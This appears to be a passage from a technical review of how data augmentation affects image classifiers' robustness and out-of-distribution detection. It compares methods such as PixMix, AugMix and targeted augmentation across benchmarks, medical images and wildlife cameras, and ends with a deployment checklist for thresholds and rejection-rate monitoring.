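If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinary network's error rate was about the same as on ImageNet-C. The table shows how many percentage points each method takes off the plain error rate of an ordinary ResNet-50, which is about 58% on both tests.

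| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a square patch) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while the broader methods AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half. Robust networks that don't depend mainly on augmentation show no consistent loss, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) similarly describes training with noise as helping mainly against fine-grained corruptions.

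Results for PixMix partly answer this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it lowers the error on the same dissimilar corruptions from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix lowers it only to 56.5%. But Mintun and colleagues chose those corruptions to differ from ImageNet-C, and they may still resemble the fractals that PixMix mixes into training images. Concentric sine waves and single-frequency noise, for instance, lay a regular pattern over the photograph, much as PixMix does. Computing the distance between PixMix's alterations and each corruption would show whether its large gain comes from such resemblances.

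Mintun and colleagues advise splitting types of corruption into groups, as one splits data. One group can guide the choice of augmentation, and a dissimilar group should stay unused until the final test.

### Real photographs with one change at a time

Artificial damage can't imitate an unusual car body or a bus seen from below. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, collected photographs of ten everyday categories, such as cars, chairs and boats, in which one property differs from the training data. They found many of them by searching for odd combinations like "car" and "hotdog". They made the occlusion pictures themselves, by pasting animals, plants and people over the objects. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the ten categories had these accuracies:

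| What changes | Ordinary | Style transfer | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.9% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| Weather | 71.5% | 69.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Context | 65.1% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Texture | 67.6% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
| Shape | 68.7% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Pose | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 76.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with changes in appearance but slightly hurts with new shapes and poses. Their classification results show this harm only for style transfer, which loses 3.1 points on shape and 0.5 on pose. PixMix gains 0.3 points on shape and loses 0.1 on pose, both within the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that it does little for classification of new shapes and poses. In their object-detection experiment, where the model must also locate the object,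 PixMix improves results by 2 points or more on both new shapes and new poses.

The appearance results are also weaker than the summary suggests. PixMix gains 1.4 points on unchanged pictures, so its gains on context (1.8) and occlusion (1.3) may reflect generally better classification. Only its gain on weather (4.1) is clearly larger than the gain on unchanged pictures. It gains just 0.3 points on new textures, where one might expect texture mixing to help most.

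Changes that occur together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. An unusual pose lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.8 points, and an unusual context lowers it by 18.8. If these losses simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 57.3%, but it was 43.5%. Testing each change separately can therefore make a system look safer than it is. The benchmark doesn't include new classes, so it doesn't test whether PixMix's detector would accept these pictures.

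### Keeping the useful part of the background

Some of the background in training pictures may be worth keeping, even though changing all of it can stop a model from using it as a shortcut. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa et al., 2023) gives the example of wildlife cameras at fixed sites. The number of trees behind an animal is incidental, but the habitat, such as savanna or rainforest, helps identify the species, since wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. Habitat is most useful when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

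Targeted augmentation of wildlife photos cuts out the animal and pastes it only onto backgrounds from cameras that have also recorded that species. For microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals, the augmentation varies the colour of the stain but leaves the cells unchanged. For birdsong, it pastes each call onto recordings from the same region. All the tests used cameras, hospitals or microphones absent from training. The wildlife and birdsong figures are macro F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications and give rare species the same weight as common ones.

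| Training | Wildlife, F1 | Pathology, accuracy | Birdsong, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | – | 27.8% |
| Best competing method | 33.3% | 75.3% | 31.8% |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7% | – | 33.7% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

Pasting animals onto any background beats the competing methods, so most of the wildlife gain doesn't depend on preserving the habitat. Preserving the habitat adds another 1.8 points, and the equivalent step for birdsong adds 4.1 points.

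A simplified linear model explains the ranking. Let $R$ be the extra error from ignoring everything that varies between sites, including habitat. An augmentation that randomises all of it costs $R$ however many sites supply training data. Without targeted augmentation, the extra error is at least

$$R\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of training sites and $p$ the number of site-dependent features. With 100 cameras and 500 such features, that is 80% of $R$. Taking more photographs with the same cameras doesn't lower this bound, because the accidental features of each site still coincide with its habitat. Randomising only the accidental features leaves far fewer for the network to learn, and the extra error then shrinks quickly as sites are added.

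The competing methods included RandAugment, Cutout, mixup and CutMix, but none that mixed in textures. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) extends the approach to photographs of galaxies from two telescopes. PixMix mixes in fractals regardless of whether a feature reflects habitat or is incidental, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to match a targeted method when the user knows what varies between sites.

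### Ink, scanners and hospital tags

In medical images, a detector's performance can depend heavily on a detail of the shift, such as the colour of a mark. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial parts. In the skin photographs, they sorted pen marks and colour charts by colour. The Mahalanobis score, a common detector, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Red resembles the lesions that the classifier examines, so the marks most like the lesions were the easiest to detect. Recolouring the same charts by computer let them rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause.

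Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis score discounts directions in which the features of the training images already vary a lot, and changes in colour lie largely along those directions. Feature-based detectors lost more performance than those based on the classifier's confidence, which is a reason for caution about distance-based scores, even though they hold up well across training methods. If a hospital tests its detector only on red pen marks, the detector could perform much worse than expected on black ones.

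Boland and colleagues tested general augmentations against artificial shortcuts. They used faint noise to imitate differences between scanners, and a small, randomly placed square to imitate a hospital tag or medical device. In training, the shortcut matched the diagnosis 85% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the share of disease cases found when the shortcut matches the diagnosis and the share found when it contradicts the diagnosis.

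| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.5 | 42.3 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Mixup | 69.9 | 33.6 | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| Cutout | 81.0 | 37.4 | 51.1 | 26.2 |
| CutMix | 73.3 | 9.7 | 65.3 | 8.2 |
| Learning from a shortcut-free teacher | 34.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

CutMix nearly removes the effect of the square, but it doesn't reduce the effect of noise in X-rays, and it more than doubles the gap for noise in skin photographs. A hospital that had tested CutMix only with tags would have wrongly expected it to help with new scanners. Boland and colleagues didn't test texture mixing, so we don't know whether fractals would mask scanner noise or hide signs of disease.

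### Large pretrained models

Many users now start from a model pretrained on a very large set of images, such as CLIP, which learned from images with captions, or DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. There appears to be no published test of texture mixing on either model, so it is unclear whether PixMix's results carry over to them.

The closest evidence is about the models themselves and a different augmentation. Zhang and colleagues compared DINOv2 and CLIP with a conventionally trained transformer of the same size, in the standard and full-spectrum tests. DINOv2 with a newly trained last layer detected unfamiliar pictures better than the conventional model in every comparison. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far-OOD inputs but had mixed results on near-OOD ones.

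Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model with their targeted augmentations. Accuracy on slides from new hospitals rose from 96.0% to 97.1%, and F1 on images from new wildlife cameras rose from 43.5% to 45.5%. Even without augmentation, CLIP beat their smaller networks trained with the augmentations, which scored 90.5% and 36.5%. Switching to a stronger pretrained model may therefore help more than any augmentation, although targeted augmentation still adds a little.

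### Before and after deployment

A benchmark can't include every wet lens or new scanner, so the final test has to come from the place where the system will work:

1. List the changes to expect in known classes, such as weather, new cameras and pen marks, and the new classes likely to appear. For each change, decide whether the system should accept the picture, reject it, or accept it only when the label is correct.
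2. Build a test set for each change, at several strengths. Include some likely combinations, and some new classes under the same conditions. Keep at least one change that resembles none of the training augmentations for the final test.
3. Measure accuracy and detection separately on every set, for the augmented network and for a control network with the same amount of training.
4. Set the threshold on familiar pictures in the mixture of conditions expected in use.
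5. Record the rejection rate in a trial, and keep watching it afterwards.

Step 4 differs from common practice. *CAMEO* (2026), a framework for diagnosing skin conditions, sets its threshold at the 5th percentile of scores on familiar validation images, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. That suits its purpose of flagging outside images that differ from the training data. The 95% doesn't extend to known conditions photographed with another camera. Invented figures for the wildlife camera show what is at stake:

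| Threshold accepts 95% of | Clear known animals accepted | Blurred known animals accepted | New animals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| A mixture with 20% blurred | 97.5% | 85% | 55% |
| Blurred pictures | 99% | 95% | 75% |

The lower threshold accepts more blurred dogs but also more pangolins. If 75% is unacceptable, the system needs a better detector or a cleaner lens, because moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. If the system can distinguish the conditions, for instance by the time of day, it can use a separate threshold for each.

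The rejection rate in step 5 mixes two causes. If $\pi$ is the share of new animals, and the detector rejects a share $r_k$ of known animals and $r_n$ of new ones, then

$$\text{rejection rate} = (1-\pi)\,r_k + \pi\,r_n$$

With the mixture threshold and 2% new animals, the rate is 5.8%. It rises to 9.5% if a dirty lens blurs half the pictures instead of a fifth, and to 9.4% if the blur stays at a fifth but new animals increase to 11%. Because the two rates are nearly the same, someone has to look at a sample of the rejected pictures before deciding whether to clean the lens or add a class.

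A steady rejection rate can also be misleading. Suppose a new species makes up a tenth of the pictures and resembles dogs so closely that the detector rejects only 10% of them. The overall rejection rate rises from 5.8% to 6.3%. Nobody would notice this rise on 1,000 pictures a day, because the standard error of the rate is about 0.7 points. The operator therefore needs to check accepted pictures as well. Nearly a tenth of them show the new species, so a random sample of 50 would almost certainly contain at least one.
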